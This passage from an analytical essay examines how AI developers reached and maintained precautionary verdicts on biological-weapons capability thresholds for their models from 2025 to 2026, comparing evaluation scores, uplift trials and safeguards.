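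The companies announced their verdicts with little direct evidence. None of them could have known the trial's result at the time, and the trial had not started when Anthropic released Opus 4. According to the METR essay, such a trial should have happened earlier. The main obstacle was time rather than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but setting it up took four people more than a year, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the quicker tests.

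Without laboratory evidence, the verdicts depended heavily on the burden of proof. The trial is much less useful for judging whether the models' abilities were new in kind, because no group worked with older models. It also cannot show whether OpenAI was right to clear o3 when Anthropic had restricted Opus 4, because the AI group could use both models.

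## What became of the provisional verdicts

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it was still evaluating the model and might lift the stronger protections. It had published no final finding by October 2026. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4". Anthropic's policy log has no entry up to May 2026 that confirms or withdraws the verdict. Anthropic (2026) now lists Opus 4 as retired in its Transparency Hub, a public page of model summaries.

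OpenAI kept using the wording of its ChatGPT agent verdict for new models. Only Google settled its doubt about a 2025 model, concluding in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the critical level.

### The wording from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold it now calls *CB-1*. This threshold covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons. The table follows the companies' wording for CB-1 and its counterparts at OpenAI and Google.

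| Date | Model | Wording or finding | Evidence the company cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" | Automated tests, scores close to Opus 4's |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | No "definitive evidence", but treated as High | Tests of the model, scores close to o3's |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Modest gains over Opus 4.1 |
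| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ruled out | Most scores below Sonnet 4's |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Critical level not reached | Reassessment published with Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "high uncertainty" | Automated tests and Opus 4's earlier results |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | "We think it is capable" of such help | Same treatment as Sonnet 4.6 |
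| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Tests "met our threshold for High capability" | Six tests of the model |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "difficult to say with full confidence" | More capable than models already under protection |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "we treat it as having that capability" | As capable as models already under protection |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as meeting the threshold | Four automated tests |

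### Anthropic's chain of comparisons

Anthropic applied the Opus 4 verdict to its first successor, Opus 4.1, without making a new decision. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 explains that the policy required a new assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant at least four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and Opus 4.1 had neither. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, without expert red-teaming or trials with people. Opus 4.1 scored 86% on the first long virology task and 67% on the second, compared with 84% and 72% for Opus 4. Anthropic also found that its May card had given wrong scores for two criteria in the DNA screening test. Both models still failed on the corrected scores.

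Sonnet 4.5 followed in September. Anthropic had cleared the previous mid-sized model, Sonnet 4, only four months earlier, but Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.1 on several biology tests. The different verdicts on the two Sonnet models are therefore consistent with steady improvement past a fixed threshold.

By September 2026, the wording for Opus 5.5 sounded more definite. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help because it is "broadly as capable as previous models" that the company had "conservatively treated" the same way. Anthropic had placed those models under protection by comparing them with earlier ones, going back to Opus 4. The February risk report explains that since Opus 4's launch, Anthropic had required ASL-3 for every model that automated tests showed to have similar or greater general capabilities. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for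 Opus 4.6, but reprinted Opus 4's uplift of 2.53, which was below the limit of 2.8.

Knowing that a model is more capable than Opus 4 can justify keeping the safeguards, but it doesn't establish that the model gives dangerous uplift. If, for illustration, there was a 10% chance that Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, the chance for a more capable successor is at least 10% and may be much higher, but nobody can tell how much higher from the comparison alone.

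Anthropic had stronger test results by February 2026. Its best models scored 89% and 91% on the two long virology tasks, above its rule-in line of 80%. Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench, the alarm line for that test, and scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. Yet Anthropic wrote only that its protected models "potentially" met the threshold. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and the tests used stand-ins for the dangerous work. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but they also mean that no score on such tests could have shown whether a model met the threshold.

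Anthropic's wording then went back and forth. In June 2026, it wrote of Sonnet 5, "We think it is capable" of significantly helping people with basic backgrounds. That month, it also said in its summary of Fable 5 that the underlying model had abilities in biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". In July, writing about Opus 5, it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passed the threshold for basic weapons capabilities. Opus 5 was stronger in biology than Sonnet 5, so weaker results cannot explain the less certain wording. The June sentences were probably worded loosely, since Anthropic also called its treatment of Sonnet 5 conservative.

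### The small models

Anthropic did not automatically apply the precautionary verdict to its smallest models. It cleared Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, five months after the verdict on Opus 4, because the model scored below Sonnet 4 in most categories. However, the February risk report scores Haiku 4.5 at 76% on the first virology task, between the rule-out and rule-in lines. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 with scores in the same range, so its standard for small and mid-sized models had apparently not become stricter.

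Haiku 5.5 received the opposite verdict a year later. It scored about as high as Sonnet 5, or higher, on four automated tests, and Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

The two decisions also show how the planning trial fell out of use. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it reserved this expensive trial for models below the frontier, where the result could decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. In October, it gave Haiku 5.5's position below the frontier as the reason for not running tests with experts and participants. Anthropic no longer needed the trial for its strongest models, which received protection anyway, and it had now skipped the trial for a weaker model too. Yet the trial had been the main evidence for the original verdict and was the kind of test most likely to reverse it.

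### What happened to the protections

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 filters, but by February 2026 it had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, after vetting. Customers with US security clearances could use a government version without the filters. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreaks since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that paid testers found.

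Anthropic's precautions also had a large unintended gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) drew attention to the company's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, that the filters had not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The precautions were therefore less complete for almost the first year than the company's verdict implied.

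### GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated the reasoning version as High in biology and repeated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence. SecureBio had compared that version with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
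| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

GPT-5 was slightly behind o3 on three tests and slightly ahead on one. With refusals removed, the two models scored almost the same on a long virology design task, 82.5% and 83.0%. SecureBio's testers questioned both models by hand and found them broadly similar.

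OpenAI had added a harder test of its own, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, altered them so that a model could not find them online, and wrote three questions about errors in each. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI had given no such threshold for biology in the agent's card. But GPT-5 scored only one percentage point higher than o3, so the new threshold could separate the two models only if it fell between their scores.

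The verdict on GPT-5 is better evidence of a changed standard than the verdict on ChatGPT agent. SecureBio had found that the agent could search and combine sources in ways that o3 could not, but reported no comparable advance for GPT-5. OpenAI judged both GPT-5 and o3 under the April 2025 framework, so the policy's wording also cannot explain why their verdicts differed.

OpenAI could reply that it had trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively, and that SecureBio's tests may have missed gains from long web searches in ChatGPT because they used the developer interface. It could also argue that it would have been odd to call its new flagship safe three weeks after treating a related product as High. The second argument explains why the verdicts continued once they had begun, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3.

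The other obvious difference is the safeguards, because OpenAI completed the full set for a High model only after it had released o3. Similar scores could have led to opposite verdicts because the safeguards were now ready, or because OpenAI had become less willing to give a model the benefit of the doubt. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, but it does make new test results a poor explanation for this particular verdict.

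### From "treating" to "reach"

OpenAI came closest to a positive finding in June 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for biological research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". Later in the card, however, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating this launch as High", as it had done for GPT-5.5.

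OpenAI listed six tests, all of the model alone, so the evidence does not show that a novice had succeeded at anything with its help. Four tests covered laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge, and two covered the design of proteins and DNA, which matters more to experts than to beginners. On the DNA task, OpenAI set the level for concern at beating a freely available design program 80% of the time, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short. So although "met our threshold" is stronger wording than "treating", both describe an overall judgment of test scores, and the change does not reflect a new kind of evidence.

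The protections for this model differed too. OpenAI offered it only to approved organisations and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious ones. The company relied on vetting customers instead of using automated monitors to block unsafe answers instantly.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company was "treating" all three models in the new family as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had extended the precaution from its leading models to its small ones.

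OpenAI uses firmer language where it has more direct evidence. OpenAI (2026) called GPT-6 Astra its first model to "reach" the Critical level, the one above High, in cybersecurity. A developer can let a model attack a simulated computer network from start to finish and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI had run five such scenarios, 30 times each, for GPT-5. Nobody can safely test the making of a biological weapon that way, which probably explains why the biology verdicts remained provisional while the cybersecurity verdict did not.

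### Whether evidence could change the verdicts

If the precautionary verdicts came from test results, new results should have been able to overturn them in either direction, whereas verdicts that came from a changed burden of proof should have persisted whatever the results.

Anthropic's wording changed little in response to results in either direction. The company did not declare the threshold reached when scores passed the alarm lines, and it did not lift the protections after the laboratory trial it had helped fund found no large benefit for novices. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does not include the trial among the five kinds of evidence it tabulates for this threshold. The trial appeared that month, so the omission may only reflect timing, but the company kept protecting new models through October.

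This is suggestive but not decisive evidence of a burden of proof at work. A reassuring result about the models of mid-2025 does not show that their successors are safe. Anthropic's rule applies protections to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, so as long as new models keep improving, the rule will produce the same verdict under any burden of proof. A low score by a leading model on a new and harder trial with novices would be a better test. Anthropic reported no new trial of this kind for CB-1 after the one with Opus 4.

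Evidence from actual misuse has not settled the matter either. According to WDBO (2026), a Florida radio station, Anthropic reported that people had tried to use its models between December 2025 and August 2026 for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts show that some people want this help, but not how much better a novice would do with it.

Two decisions went the other way. Anthropic cleared Haiku 4.5, which shows that its standard could still distinguish between models. Google withdrew its doubt about Deep Think, the only doubt from the summer of 2025 that any of the three companies resolved. This was easier for Google because its two-level policy let it decide that Deep Think was below the critical level and still respond to the lower alert. Anthropic and OpenAI had no middle position, so a reversal would have removed the formal reason for their main safeguards.

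Capability also rose so quickly that, in practice, the question about the 2025 models lapsed. Once Anthropic was selling stronger models and had cheaper filters to protect them, a final finding on Opus 4 would have changed very little. Anthropic made the answer unnecessary in its February risk report, where it said that its models might meet the capability threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient if they did.

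More than a year after the first verdict, Anthropic still found it difficult to say whether any model passed the threshold, though by then it no longer needed to know.

### The next threshold

Anthropic has reasoned differently about the next threshold, CB-2. Its 2025 counterpart, ASL-4, covered substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By 2026, CB-2 covered significant help for expert-backed teams in making weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

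In November 2025, Anthropic warned in its summary of Opus 4.5 that clearly ruling out this next level "may soon be difficult or impossible". In an expert trial, the model had helped meaningfully more than its predecessors, but the resulting protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 60% on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 14% for people with PhDs. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, and described the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

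That resembles the situation in May 2025, when rising scores and imprecise tests led to a precautionary verdict. This time, the company continued to rule out the danger, concluding in September 2026 that neither Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users, nor Opus 5.5 crossed the threshold. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 had found that its original ideas were weak and that its strategic judgment and calibration on technical questions were poor.

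Opus 4 also made critical errors in both the planning trial and the expert red-teaming. Anthropic did not consider those errors enough to clear Opus 4, but it cleared Mythos 5.1 on similar expert findings. The second decision would have been much harder to defend if Anthropic had asked in both cases whether the model was safely far below the threshold.

There is a case for the difference, because a model's failure is more reassuring for CB-2 than for CB-1. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace rare expertise, and experts who watch it fail to do so are testing something close to that. CB-1 concerns what a beginner could do in a laboratory, which neither an expert's conversation with the model nor a written plan can show.

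Anthropic also took some of the precautions without a provisional verdict. It applied broader safeguards to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, restricting biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. The company had needed doubt about a threshold to justify stronger protections publicly in 2025, but by 2026 it could add protections while maintaining that the model was below the next threshold.

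Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Opus 4.8 and shortly before it released Mythos 5. The company said the change was meant to follow "the threat model of concern" more closely. As with the security amendment before Opus 4, the timing suggests that Anthropic was reading its policy with particular models in mind, but does not show that the change made those models easier to clear.

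The verdicts on CB-2 now depend mostly on red-teaming by people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. These exercises are slow, and automated tests cannot yet replace them.
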